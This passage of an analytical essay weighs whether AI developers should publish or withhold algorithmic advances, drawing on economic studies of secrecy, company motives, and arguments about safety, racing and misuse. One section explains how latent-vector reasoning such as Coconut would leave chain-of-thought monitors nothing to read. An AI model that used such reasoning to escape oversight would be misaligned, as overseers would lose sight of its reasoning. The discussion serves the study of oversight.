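Kaplan's sample is also narrow, because it covers only Anthropic, which believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The statement about 10²⁶ operations applies only to "most" Claude models, so the largest may have used more, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). But Anthropic also says that outsiders usually overestimate its compute. If Mertens and colleagues used estimates that were too high, they gave Anthropic's methods too little credit.

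The estimated rate of progress also depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* counts all software improvements, shared or private, and finds that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, it would fall about 18-fold over the roughly 20 months between the midpoints of the first and last periods, compared with 7.5-fold from shared progress alone. According to a comment on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, progress looks faster when the starting point is a wasteful model such as Grok 3, because later developers can match it with much less compute.

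Many methods, like the transformer, help more in larger training runs, as Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Some of the credit therefore cannot be divided between method and scale. Mertens and colleagues assume that a new method helps equally at every scale. They tested this assumption and found no significant departure from it, but their error margins were wide enough that they could have missed one.

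Private methods therefore probably matter more at the frontier than the 80 to 90% figure suggests, and more in 2026 than in 2024. The regression cannot show how long methods stay private, because it estimates a single fixed advantage for each company over the two and a half years.

### The insider's head start

Buck and Anders tried to estimate, in months, how much outsiders are missing. They compared having a job at a frontier AI company, with access to its private information, to having a crystal ball that shows everything an outside researcher will know n months from now. They asked what n would make the two equally useful for reducing the dangers of AI. Buck guesses 2.5 months, close to the median answer from the company staff Buck asked.

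The estimate is low partly because Buck already talks to many people at these companies and hears their rumours, so a newcomer would gain more from the job. The estimate also averages over many kinds of information, much of which is hardly secret. The most important items stayed private for longer. OpenAI, for example, finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it.

Buck and Anders rank architectures and algorithms as the least useful kind of inside knowledge, because most of them make little difference to whether an AI system is safe. A competitor trying to cut its training costs might find them the most useful kind. Buck and Anders doubt that companies have many big technical secrets, since models with downloadable weights are not far behind the best private ones. But they concede that many of those models were probably distilled from the private ones, which makes the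 methods of the developers who released them look better than they are.

### Rediscovery with AI

AI systems now do research, which could greatly shorten the time an advance stays secret. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes two teams in California and Massachusetts that used the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, on a question about quantum encryption. Both obtained a proof, and they submitted their papers three hours and 18 minutes apart, about two weeks after starting. One of the authors, Seyoon Ragavan, had tried and failed to solve the problem a couple of years earlier.

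However, both teams had heard the question at the same institute that month, so they knew what to ask, and an earlier paper already contained essentially the construction that the model first proposed. By contrast, a laboratory trying to rediscover a hidden architecture may not know that it exists. But once a competitor announces a surprising result, as OpenAI did with o1, AI systems doing research could test possible explanations much faster than people can.

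They would also need chips to do it. A mathematician can check a proof without a data centre, but nobody can tell whether an architecture works at scale without training it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Ten times as much labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast if compute stays the same, so a search that would have taken 18 months takes about five. If the laboratory also has ten times the compute, the search takes less than two months. These figures depend on assumed exponents, but rivals with plenty of hardware would have an advantage in any model where progress depends on experiments.

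Faster rediscovery might not bring those rivals any closer to the laboratory with the secret, because that laboratory speeds up as well. Buck and Anders expect that a company with a clear lead could feel less pressure to release its best models and keep them for internal research, so its rivals would be searching with weaker tools. Each month of delay would also put a rival further behind. If the leader's research runs at four times its former speed, a rival two months behind is missing what used to be eight months of work.

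## What justifies publishing freely?

A laboratory that publishes an advance gives up a head start of perhaps several months or even a year. Defenders of openness argue that other researchers and the public gain more than the laboratory loses. Their best evidence, which comes from other sciences, suggests that openness speeds up research, but this is what worries people who want AI to advance more slowly. Companies also have their own reasons to publish, which seem to have influenced their behaviour more than principle has.

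### Science as common property

The sociologist Robert Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, described four norms that scientists feel bound by. One, which he called "communism", is that findings belong to everyone because each discovery draws on the work of many people. The discoverer can claim recognition but not control. Merton called secrecy "the antithesis of this norm". His example was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist who left important discoveries unpublished. Other scientists admired his talent but disapproved of his silence, even though he gained nothing from it.

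The case for publishing freely rests partly on fairness. Google's researchers built the transformer from attention, which a university group had published in 2014 and which Google paid nothing to use. If Google had kept the transformer secret, it would have benefited from open research without contributing to it.

But a debt to other scientists does not cancel duties to people whom a discovery might harm. Merton derived the norms from the goal of extending reliable knowledge, and research that serves that goal can still do damage. In a footnote added after the war, he observed that Hiroshima had made many more scientists aware of the social consequences of their work. Scientists also follow the norm of openness less strictly than his essay suggests. Ian Mitroff interviewed 42 scientists studying the Apollo moon rocks and reported in 1974 that many thought some secrecy was reasonable, for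 instance to stop others from stealing their ideas.

Publication also lets people with no stake in a claim check it. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested many published modifications of the transformer in a single code base and found that most made little difference. DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected OpenAI's published advice on model size. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI checked Chinchilla. They had to reconstruct DeepMind's data from a graph in the paper, and found that one of the study's three estimates fitted the data badly. That estimate's margin of error was so narrow that justifying it would have taken more than 600,000 training runs, while DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

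Private laboratories can correct mistakes too. OpenAI and Anthropic apparently did so before the Chinchilla paper appeared, but this meant that several companies paid for the same discovery while everyone else kept following the old advice. Publication doesn't guarantee that others can verify a result. Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers without using their authors' code, and reported in 2019 that he had succeeded with about 64%. Claims about frontier training runs are even harder to check because few outsiders could afford to repeat the runs. The argument from error correction is therefore strongest for methods that researchers can test cheaply.

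### Evidence from other sciences

Economists have studied several episodes in which access to research suddenly closed or opened. The largest began in 1914, when the First World War split scientists into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany. Journals arrived late, conferences excluded scientists from the other camp, and Allied scientists continued to boycott Central scientists after the war. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured the effect using papers from 160 journals. Compared with citations to research from home, the share of citations to recent work from the other camp fell by about 85%. Citations to the other camp's pre-war work did not fall in this way, so scientists were probably unaware of the new research rather than refusing to cite it.

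Iaria and colleagues tested whether this reduced scientists' output by comparing those who had relied on leading research from the other camp with those who had relied on research from home. American biochemists were in the first group and American biologists in the second. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Output fell at least twice as much for scientists who had depended on the top 1% of research as for those who had depended on the top 3%. The results held without chemists, many of whom had gone to work on weapons.

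The transformer paper clearly belongs in the top 1%, so this is some evidence that withholding such a paper does far more harm than withholding an ordinary one. However, the war also cut scientists off from conversations, conferences and nearly everything else the other side produced, while a laboratory that withholds one design closes off much less.

Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, studied a case where access opened up instead. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two techniques for genetically engineering mice, Cre-lox and Onco, and placed strict conditions on academics who wanted to use the animals. In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health persuaded DuPont to let academics use them without paying royalties or giving up rights to later discoveries. Murray and colleagues compared how often other papers cited 2,171 papers, each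 introducing a new mouse, before and after the agreements. The agreements covered 130 of these mice, and the researchers used the papers on the rest to estimate how citations would have changed anyway.

| Citations to papers on the newly opened mice | Change |
|---|---|
| All citations | +30% |
| In the first three years after a two-year adjustment period | +22% |
| In later years | +43% |
| Cre-lox mice, which had been harder to obtain | +47% |
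| Onco mice | +27% |
| From leading journals | +41% |
| From senior authors who had not cited the mouse before | +38% |
| From senior authors who had | +13%, statistically indistinguishable from zero |

Most of the growth came from newcomers, who also took the research in new directions, as measured by the keywords and journals of their papers. This supports the claim that openness produces more varied work because nobody, not even the discoverer, can foresee all the uses of an idea. But scientists had already read about these mice, and the change was in the cost of using them, so the study is a closer analogy to releasing code or weights than to publishing an idea.

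*Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Heidi Williams, 2012) found a similar effect for human genes. The company Celera published a draft of the genome in 2001, but until 2003 it charged substantial fees for its data and required firms to negotiate a licence for any product based on them. It lost this control over each gene once the public Human Genome Project had sequenced it. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on the traits and diseases linked to each of Celera's 1,682 genes, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Diagnostic tests existed for 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others.

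Celera's genes might have been less interesting, so Williams also followed the same genes before and after they became free, and compared genes Celera had controlled for longer and shorter periods. These tests pointed to a loss of 20 to 30%. The genes Celera had controlled still lagged years later, even though firms had known all along that the restrictions would end by 2003.

Restrictions do not always have this effect. A later study, *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019), compared successful and unsuccessful applications for gene patents and found that the patents had no important effect on later research or products. A patent makes an invention public while restricting its use, so we can infer little from this result about a laboratory that reveals nothing.

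Daniel Gross's *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022) comes closer to that case. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered the inventors behind more than 11,000 patent applications to keep them secret. It lifted nearly all the remaining orders in November 1945, so an application filed in 1940 could stay secret for years but one filed in 1945 for only months. Gross compared secret patents with others filed in the same year and technical class. For inventors without government war research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The missing citations were mostly from inventions three or four years later, after which the gap closed. Gross calls this a "lost generation" of follow-up work.

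The orders also stopped firms from selling their inventions, which probably discouraged even people who knew about the inventions from building on them. Small firms without government contracts were especially likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and Gross found effects until at least 1960. The orders did keep the inventions secret, though. Technical words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents became more common in other patents and in books only from 1945.

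### What this means for AI

A six-month embargo in AI is much shorter than most wartime secrecy orders, and an embargoed discovery is more likely to leak or be repeated elsewhere. The field may therefore lose some early follow-up work and then recover, as fields under wartime secrecy did after 1945. Permanent secrecy about a design that nobody rediscovers would do more harm, but judging by the past few years, it would be hard to maintain.

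After Google published the transformer, outsiders improved it. In 2021 Jianlin Su and colleagues at Zhuiyi Technology, a company in Shenzhen, published a way to mark word order by rotating the query and key vectors. Google used this method a year later in PaLM, then its largest language model. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, published FlashAttention, which gives the same result as ordinary attention but moves far less data in and out of a chip's main memory. It made training GPT-2 up to three times as fast. Any laboratory, including Google, could then use these improvements.

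It is less clear that publication made AI research more varied. People applied the transformer to images, proteins and robots, but many stopped working on rival architectures. Iaria and colleagues found that after 1914 the titles of papers from the two camps became less alike, which suggests that isolated groups explored different problems. Openness can bring in new people with new uses for an idea while drawing them all towards the same basic design. If the transformer is a dead end for some purposes, a more secretive field might have discovered this sooner, though it would also have duplicated much work.

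All of this evidence indicates that openness accelerates research. The size of the effect on frontier AI is uncertain, because a 30% increase in follow-up papers does not mean that the best systems improve 30% faster. In the simple model that Tadepalli applied to Anthropic, 30% more research labour with the same compute would speed up progress by roughly 15%. The 15% figure is only an illustration, since follow-up papers in mouse research are a poor measure of labour in an AI laboratory.

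In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated whether openness speeds up AI from whether faster AI is desirable. He thought faster AI was desirable in the short and medium term, mainly for its economic benefits, but worried that openness could intensify racing later, when AI becomes far more powerful. An AI researcher who defends publication because it speeds up progress also has to show that society can cope with the faster pace, whereas a cancer researcher can usually treat faster progress as a benefit without further argument.

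Bostrom also points out that openness can slow research if it removes the reward for doing it. A rule that made every company publish might reduce investment, because companies could no longer profit as much from their ideas. Celera may be an example of how the prospect of profit speeds up research. The Human Genome Project had planned to finish in 2005, but brought the date forward to 2003 after Celera announced that it would sequence the genome within three years. Celera's restrictions then held back research on its genes, but it might never have tried to sequence the genome without the prospect of selling exclusive data. However, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) found in the published version of their study that easier access did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. That is reassuring about academics, who do not depend on profits to fund their work, but less so about an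 AI company whose investors expect a return.

When one laboratory chooses to publish, its rivals can still keep their own secrets and profit from them. Bostrom thinks the laboratory's choice probably speeds up research, especially when the work is theoretical, but he also cites an economic model in which free ideas from a philanthropist crowd out so much commercial research that growth falls.

### Spreading power

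Openness may also be justified because it prevents a few companies from controlling a powerful technology. Anyone could read the transformer paper, and people far from Silicon Valley used it. Masakhane, a volunteer network of African researchers, reported in 2020 that it had built translation systems for more than 30 African languages, many of which commercial services had neglected. Its members could train small transformers in free online notebooks. Su's group in Shenzhen and DeepSeek in Hangzhou improved the architecture itself.

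Yet a method whose gain grows with compute helps the largest developers most. To see how this affects the distribution of power, suppose one of two large developers discovers a new architecture. Each large developer has 100 units of compute, and a small developer has 1. The architecture makes compute ten times as effective for the large developers but only twice as effective for the small one. The table shows each developer's effective compute, which is the amount it would need to get the same results with the old method.

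| | Discoverer | Large rival | Small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| The discoverer keeps it secret | 1,000 | 100 | 1 |
| The discoverer publishes it | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 |

If the architecture stays secret, the discoverer has ten times the effective compute of its rival and 1,000 times that of the small developer. Publication removes the discoverer's advantage over its rival and halves its advantage over the small developer. But the rival's advantage over the small developer grows from 100-fold to 500-fold. Publishing therefore protects against domination by a single company much better than it protects small developers against large ones.

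The historical studies are also mixed on who benefits most from openness. Gross found that secrecy hurt large firms less, perhaps because they had other projects to turn to, which suggests that openness matters most to small firms. But in the study of the First World War, scientists with above-average productivity lost between 5 and 15 times as much output as the rest when they were cut off from foreign work, which suggests that the most productive researchers made the most use of what others published.

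A university or a poorer country can still gain a great deal without catching up to companies like OpenAI. A hospital that wants to transcribe patients' speech in Yoruba, for example, only needs a model that works. For such users, though, downloadable weights are often more useful than a paper. The case for publishing the design itself is strongest for groups that can afford to build models, including states and companies that some people would rather exclude. Many US officials see DeepSeek's rise as a threat, while many people in China see it as evidence that openness spreads power as intended.

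### What safety researchers need to know

Researchers who study a model's internal workings need to know which computations it performs. In 2021 a team at Anthropic analysed very small transformers by working out what each attention head contributed to the output. The team found pairs of heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next again. They could not have done this without the formula for attention.

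A design can also determine whether a safety method works. Many developers monitor the reasoning that models write out before they answer. In December 2024 researchers at Meta and the University of California, San Diego described Coconut, a method in which a language model reasons by feeding internal vectors back into itself instead of writing words. A monitor that reads text would have nothing to read during those steps. In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations warned that new architectures could remove this oversight, and asked developers to consider this when choosing a design. Outsiders can't tell how much to trust such monitoring unless they know whether a model still reasons in words.

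None of this requires a company to publish everything. It could state that its model reasons only in text but withhold the training method, or it could share the full design with selected safety researchers who agree to keep it confidential. Bostrom favours this kind of partial openness, which lets outsiders contribute to a project's safety work.

Buck and Anders's view that most architectural secrets matter little for safety is plausible as long as the best private models resemble the ones researchers can download. If a company replaced the transformer with a very different architecture, methods developed on public models might stop working on its systems, and outsiders might not find out for some time. The argument for disclosure is therefore weak for a trick that makes training 10% cheaper, but much stronger for a change to a model's reasoning or memory.

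### Why companies publish

Bostrom lists several ways a firm can profit from research it gives away, so a company may publish even if it believes none of these arguments. Doing original research keeps its staff able to understand and use other people's discoveries, an ability economists call absorptive capacity. Copying takes time, so the firm still has a head start. It may also own something that the idea makes more valuable. A mining company with hard-to-reach ore gains from a new extraction technique even if other mines copy it. Similarly, Google, which designs its own AI chips and rents them to customers, could gain from an architecture that increased demand for them.

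Recruitment is probably the best documented of these reasons in AI. Researchers want to publish because papers show their skill to future employers, and Bostrom expects this motive to be strongest among the most capable young people, who have the most to gain from being noticed. He adds that this motive gives a company reason to avoid secrecy but not to avoid patents. Google both published and patented the transformer.

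A company can also publish to weaken a rival. Giving away something similar to what a competitor sells lowers the price the competitor can charge. Mark Zuckerberg came close to this argument in a July 2024 letter defending Meta's release of its Llama models. He wrote that Meta did not sell access to its models, so releasing them did not undercut its revenue as it would for a company that did. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, as Meta had depended on Apple's phones. The letter was about weights, but the same reasoning applies to the long technical paper Meta published with them.

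In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business publication Waves, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that secrecy offers only temporary protection when a technology is changing fast, and that even OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. He saw DeepSeek's lasting advantage as its team and what they had learned together, so he thought the company lost almost nothing by publishing papers. He added that engineers find it rewarding when others follow their work, and that openness earns a company respect, which helps it attract talent. Liang also had a motive closer to Merton's. He said Chinese companies had spent decades profiting from technology that others had invented, and China should now contribute its share.

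The claim that protection is temporary fits the evidence that rivals tend to catch up within about a year. The claim that a company loses almost nothing by publishing was easier for DeepSeek to make than for most companies, because High-Flyer, a hedge fund Liang had also founded, paid for its research. DeepSeek was also behind the US leaders and little known outside China, so it had more to gain from attention and less to lose from imitation. Liang may well have been sincere about contributing, but publishing also served DeepSeek's interests in 2024.

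Other Chinese developers have given more commercial reasons, mostly for releasing weights. Justin Wong, who worked on Moonshot's Kimi K2, wrote in July 2025 that a closed model would have attracted far less attention. Within a day of the release, outsiders had adapted K2 to run on Apple computers and produced a compressed version, work that Moonshot's small team could not have taken on. Wong also thought openness forced the company to build a better model, because it could not hide weaknesses behind extra software on its own servers. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has said free models create demand for the company's cloud business. But when Alibaba released Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, in September 2025, it kept the weights private.

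Whether a company sells what its research improves may be a better guide to how freely it publishes than whether it is ahead of its competitors. OpenAI roughly followed the pattern of publishing while behind and stopping once it led, but Google tightened its rules just after ChatGPT had made it look slow, when it had a search business to defend. Meta gave models away when they supported its social networks and became more guarded as it began to spend far more on building the most advanced AI.

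Merton's account helps explain why the norm of openness gave way so easily. In his account, recognition is the only property scientists have in their discoveries, and they have to publish to gain it, so ambitious scientists have a reason to follow the norm. A researcher at a frontier company also owns shares, which may be worth more if a discovery stays secret. Colleagues and rivals who try to hire the researcher know who made the discovery, so the researcher can now gain both money and a reputation without publishing.

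Funders can require openness where the private rewards for it are weak. In 1996 the leaders of the largest laboratories in the Human Genome Project met in Bermuda and agreed to post new gene sequences online within 24 hours. Williams notes that laboratories that broke the rule could expect it to count against their next application for public money. Governments and charities could attach similar conditions to the AI research they fund, but they fund very little frontier work. The companies and investors who fund the rest have no comparable reason to insist on publication.

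## What ethical grounds are there for withholding an advance?

A researcher with no commercial interest in secrecy might still want to withhold an advance because publishing it could harm people. Publishing might leave too little time for safety research, push developers to cut precautions, or give a dangerous capability to people or states that would abuse it. These arguments are stronger for an advance made shortly before AI becomes very dangerous than for one made years earlier. They also depend on what the laboratory does with the method it withholds.

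Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in 2011 for a risk that arises from the spread of true information. According to the EA Forum's *Information hazard*, whether people should suppress such information depends partly on moral questions, such as whether knowledge is good in itself, and partly on predictions about what suppression would achieve.

### Ethical and commercial reasons

In March 2023 Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* gave an ethical reason for generally not publishing research on capabilities, which was that the company did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". A year later Albergotti reported that Anthropic withheld such findings for competitive reasons. Both could be true, since either is reason enough to withhold findings. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the statement, Matuschak finds it troubling that the company never discussed incentives.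 Its founders, funders and employees would all gain from going faster, so Matuschak wants a much fuller account of why they would hold back.

Commercial and ethical motives for withholding are easier to tell apart when they lead to different actions. A company that hides a method to protect its profits will still want to sell the resulting product. A company that worries about speeding up its rivals may have to hide the product too, because an impressive result shows competitors what to look for, as o1 did. Anthropic once held back a product in this way. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and offered it to others only when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Waiting meant giving up a chance to launch a chatbot before ChatGPT, which is good evidence of an ethical motive. But by Kaplan's account, some of the Claude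 models Anthropic released in 2026 advanced the frontier. The company still withholds capability research, which, unlike holding back a product, also protects its business.

In his email of January 2016, Sutskever also mixed the two kinds of reason. He defended openness as a way to recruit, and becoming secretive later as a way to avoid danger. OpenAI (2024) quoted the email in the main text of its public reply to Musk, but ended the quotation just before the clause about recruitment.

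The 2018 charter contains a promise that is harder to explain by commercial interest. OpenAI wrote that it feared a late race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. However, OpenAI itself would decide which projects qualified.

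### Time for safety research

The simplest ethical argument for withholding is about time:

1. Making very advanced AI safe will take research that nobody has done yet.
2. Publishing a capability advance makes such AI arrive sooner.
3. Publication speeds up the safety research by less.

Therefore, publication leaves more of the safety research undone when the AI arrives.

Bostrom gives two reasons to expect safety research to gain less from openness than other AI research does. Safety researchers would probably share their results anyway, and their work may be harder to divide among many people. If openness sped up AI development, society would also have less time to improve its institutions. But he considers the argument fairly weak, because he expects a little more openness to have at most a modest effect on the speed of development.

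Withholding one large advance could have more effect than that, but outsiders may catch up before the delay does any good. In the earlier model of a late start, they make up one month of delay every five months, so a six-month delay is gone after two and a half years. If AI becomes dangerous five years after the discovery, safety researchers get no extra time.

Safety researchers also need capable models to study, which Anthropic gives as one reason for doing capability research. If the most useful safety work can start only once a system exists, an extra month before that point helps less than an extra month after it. Compute budgets also keep growing during a delay, so developers who get a method six months late can immediately apply it with twice the compute. They would then spend less time in the early stages, when researchers could have studied the method's problems in weaker systems.

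The value of extra time depends on how hard the safety problem is. Anthropic describes a range of possibilities. At one end, existing techniques are nearly good enough, and a delay mostly postpones the benefits of AI. At the other end, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, so extra time helps only if people use it to stop development. Delay is most valuable in between, where a large research effort would succeed given enough time. Anthropic does not claim to know which situation we are in.

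### Room to pause

Bostrom was more worried that openness would keep developers close together. His argument can be put like this:

1. If all developers have the same methods, they differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them stay close to the leader.
2. Making a very advanced AI safe may take extra work after the rest of the system is finished, or may make the system less capable.
3. A leader with a close rival cannot accept either cost without losing its lead.
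4. With enough close rivals, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

Therefore, openness makes it more likely that the first very advanced AI is unsafe.

Bostrom imagines a safety measure that takes six months to design, build and test. A developer with a nine-month lead can do this work and still finish first, while one with a three-month lead may lose to a less careful rival. He also considers a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A leader could accept that handicap for a while only if no rival was close.

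The number of rivals matters because it takes only one careless developer to cause a disaster. If each close rival independently has a 10% chance of skipping the safety work, the chance that at least one of n rivals skips it is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

This gives 19% for two rivals and 65% for ten.

OpenAI acknowledged this pressure in its April 2025 safety framework, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to Fortune (2025). Max Tegmark, president of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, told the magazine that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

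Withholding a method could plausibly give a laboratory time for a six-month pause, since leading rivals have often needed between a few months and a year to catch up. It probably could not give the laboratory several years. The method would still make the laboratory more powerful, though, and the laboratory might use its lead to go faster instead of pausing. It would then have a more capable AI without having done any more safety work.

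Recent reports about unreleased models suggest that this danger is real. In *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that companies have often not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between the power of AI and people's control over it. *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or even whether to train them.

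Keeping a model inside the company would protect the public from some kinds of misuse. But the company could still use the model to build the next one, and outsiders would find it harder to see how far ahead it was. Brinton argues in *If it's not safe for the public* that this makes the AI race worse, and proposes that companies be allowed to use only publicly released models in their own research. The same objection applies to a secret architecture. A laboratory that withholds one for safety but trains ever larger models with it denies its rivals the method without making anyone safer.

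Bostrom's argument also assumes that the leader is more careful than its rivals. If it is less careful, secrecy stops a more careful developer from overtaking it. Bostrom notes that most groups will probably consider themselves exceptionally safety-minded whether or not they are, so a laboratory's confidence in its own caution is poor evidence that it is cautious. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* complained that OpenAI and Anthropic, both supposedly careful, were speeding up AI by racing each other.

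Even if the argument is right, it does not apply equally at all times. Bostrom points out that research published long before the final stage of the race would probably have spread by then even without publication. By that standard, Google did little harm when it published the transformer in 2017, since outsiders would probably have caught up by now even if withholding it had delayed them by 18 months. An advance found today might still matter in the final stage. A laboratory could therefore publish openly at first and stop later, but its early openness would not be a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

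### When is a six-month delay worth it?

Whether delay is good also depends on how much weight future generations get relative to people alive now. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, as Bostrom observes, and very advanced AI might greatly reduce that rate. People who give priority to those now alive therefore have a strong reason to want such AI soon. People who give equal weight to future generations care more about whether humanity survives, and might accept a long delay for a slightly lower risk of extinction.

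The two groups may also disagree about races between AI developers. A close race makes it less likely that one developer keeps all the benefits. For someone alive today, a modest share of enormous wealth may be nearly as good as a large share, and far better than nothing. Bostrom therefore thinks a close race is easier to defend from the viewpoint of people now alive, even though it increases the risk of extinction.

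An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. Suppose that withholding a method delays very advanced AI by six months. There are 8 billion people, and 0.8% of them die each year, so 32 million die during the delay. Suppose that AI would have prevented a quarter of those deaths, or 8 million. In return, the extra safety work reduces the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by an amount Δ. For people now alive, the delay is worth it if

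Δ × 8 billion > 8 million

which means that Δ has to be more than 0.1 percentage points. If the delay lowers the risk from 10% to 9.5%, it saves 40 million lives on average and costs 8 million, for a net gain of 32 million. If it only lowers the risk from 10% to 9.95%, it saves 4 million and still costs 8 million.

So far this assumes that withholding works. Let w be the chance that it really delays the frontier, and let x be any increase in the risk of catastrophe caused by secrecy itself, for example because outsiders can't find flaws in a laboratory's safety methods. As a share of the people now alive, the expected gain is

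w(Δ − 0.1%) − x

If the method leaks at once, withholding it causes no delay, so there are none of the benefits or harms of delay. But secrecy may still do harm. The table uses the reduction from 10% to 9.5%.

| Chance that withholding delays the frontier | Expected lives saved if secrecy does no harm | Increase in risk from secrecy that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32 million | 0.4 percentage points |
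| 50% | 16 million | 0.2 percentage points |
| 10% | 3.2 million | 0.04 percentage points |

A laboratory that expects its secret to leak within weeks therefore needs to be nearly certain that secrecy does no harm.

Now suppose that, if humanity survives, a hundred times as many people will live in the future as live today. The reduction in risk that justifies the delay falls to about 0.001 percentage points, because 8 million deaths are few compared with so many future lives. But any increase in risk from secrecy also does a hundred times as much harm. The decision then depends almost entirely on whether wΔ is larger than x, that is, whether secrecy makes extinction less likely overall, so someone who cares about future generations should not automatically favour secrecy.

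Nobody has good estimates of Δ, w or x. The calculation also treats a death that AI would have prevented as equal to a death that AI causes. Many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, so they would accept a longer delay.

### Misuse

On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, emailed Musk to warn that OpenAI's plan to open-source AI could be "actually very dangerous". He linked to the Slate Star Codex post "Should AI Be Open?". Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from court records. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Sutskever was responding to the blog post when he wrote in an email that it was fine not to share the science.

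Sutskever explained that the post was about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves extremely fast. He argued that if one happened, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" build unsafe AI. But Musk had recently told a journalist that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", a remark that Bostrom quotes.

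Applied to a training method or an architecture, the argument from misuse has these steps:

1. The new method reduces the compute needed for a dangerous capability.
2. Some people who could not afford that capability before now can.
3. Some of them would use it to do serious harm.
4. Defenders do not gain enough from the method to prevent that harm.

Therefore, publishing the method increases the expected harm from misuse.

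Sutskever's mention of hardware is important because readers of a paper still have to pay for the training run. Suppose a dangerous capability costs $500 million to train and a new method cuts the cost tenfold. Publishing the method would newly bring the capability within reach of those who can spend between $50 million and $500 million, mostly companies, governments and very rich individuals. They might have got there soon anyway. If other advances cut the compute needed sixfold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for all software progress, those advances would achieve the same tenfold reduction in about fifteen months.

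One paper is therefore unlikely to give a lone attacker a dangerous model, but the effects of many papers add up. Two more tenfold improvements would cut the cost from $50 million to $500,000, which many more groups could pay. Whether disclosure helps attackers more than defenders also varies by field.

Architectures are also hard to restrict to good uses. Bostrom notes that basic AI research produces general techniques rather than, say, the code for an autonomous weapon. A laboratory that hides a general architecture to stop a few attackers also withholds it from hospitals and translators. The case for withholding is stronger for a narrow technique whose main use is harmful.

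Past fears of misuse have sometimes been exaggerated. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model in 2019 because it was unsure how the weights would affect society. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls this "a misplaced worry", though he credits it with leading OpenAI to release its models in stages. GPT-2 was very weak by today's standards, so one false alarm is little reason to dismiss similar concerns now.

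### Staying ahead of other states

Some people want to withhold advances mainly from rival governments. They argue that very advanced AI will bring great military and economic power, that some states would build it less carefully or use it worse than others, and that publishing a method gives the method to those states. They conclude that laboratories in the more careful countries should keep their best methods secret. OpenAI accepts part of this argument in its principles for work with national security agencies, which state that democracies should not lack powerful AI while their adversaries use it without similar commitments to rights and the rule of law.

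Secrecy is unlikely to preserve such a lead for long. DeepSeek's R1 followed o1 by only four months. Chinese laboratories also publish methods that US companies can use. The people who judge other states to be less careful often work for governments or companies that would benefit from the lead.

This kind of secrecy may also intensify the race. A government that can't see what its rival has may assume the worst and speed up. Bostrom expects developers to be more cautious if they believe they will share in the benefits even if someone else builds advanced AI first. A country that openly tries to stay ahead signals to others that they should not expect to share. But Bostrom also cites a simple model in which developers take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. Secrecy about capabilities could therefore reduce racing in some circumstances, and the evidence does not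 show which effect is larger.

The argument from rival states also conflicts with the argument about room to pause. A laboratory six months ahead can spend its lead on safety work or keep it, but it cannot do both. *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have accused managers of putting the technology race above safety, and mentions competition with China as one of the managers' concerns.

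Secrecy also concentrates power in the hands of whoever keeps the secret. Bostrom uses a simple model to explain why it favours large groups. Suppose that advanced AI requires k key ideas, and that each researcher finds any particular one at a rate of r per year. The chance that a group of n researchers finds all of them within y years is

(1 − e^(−rny))ᵏ

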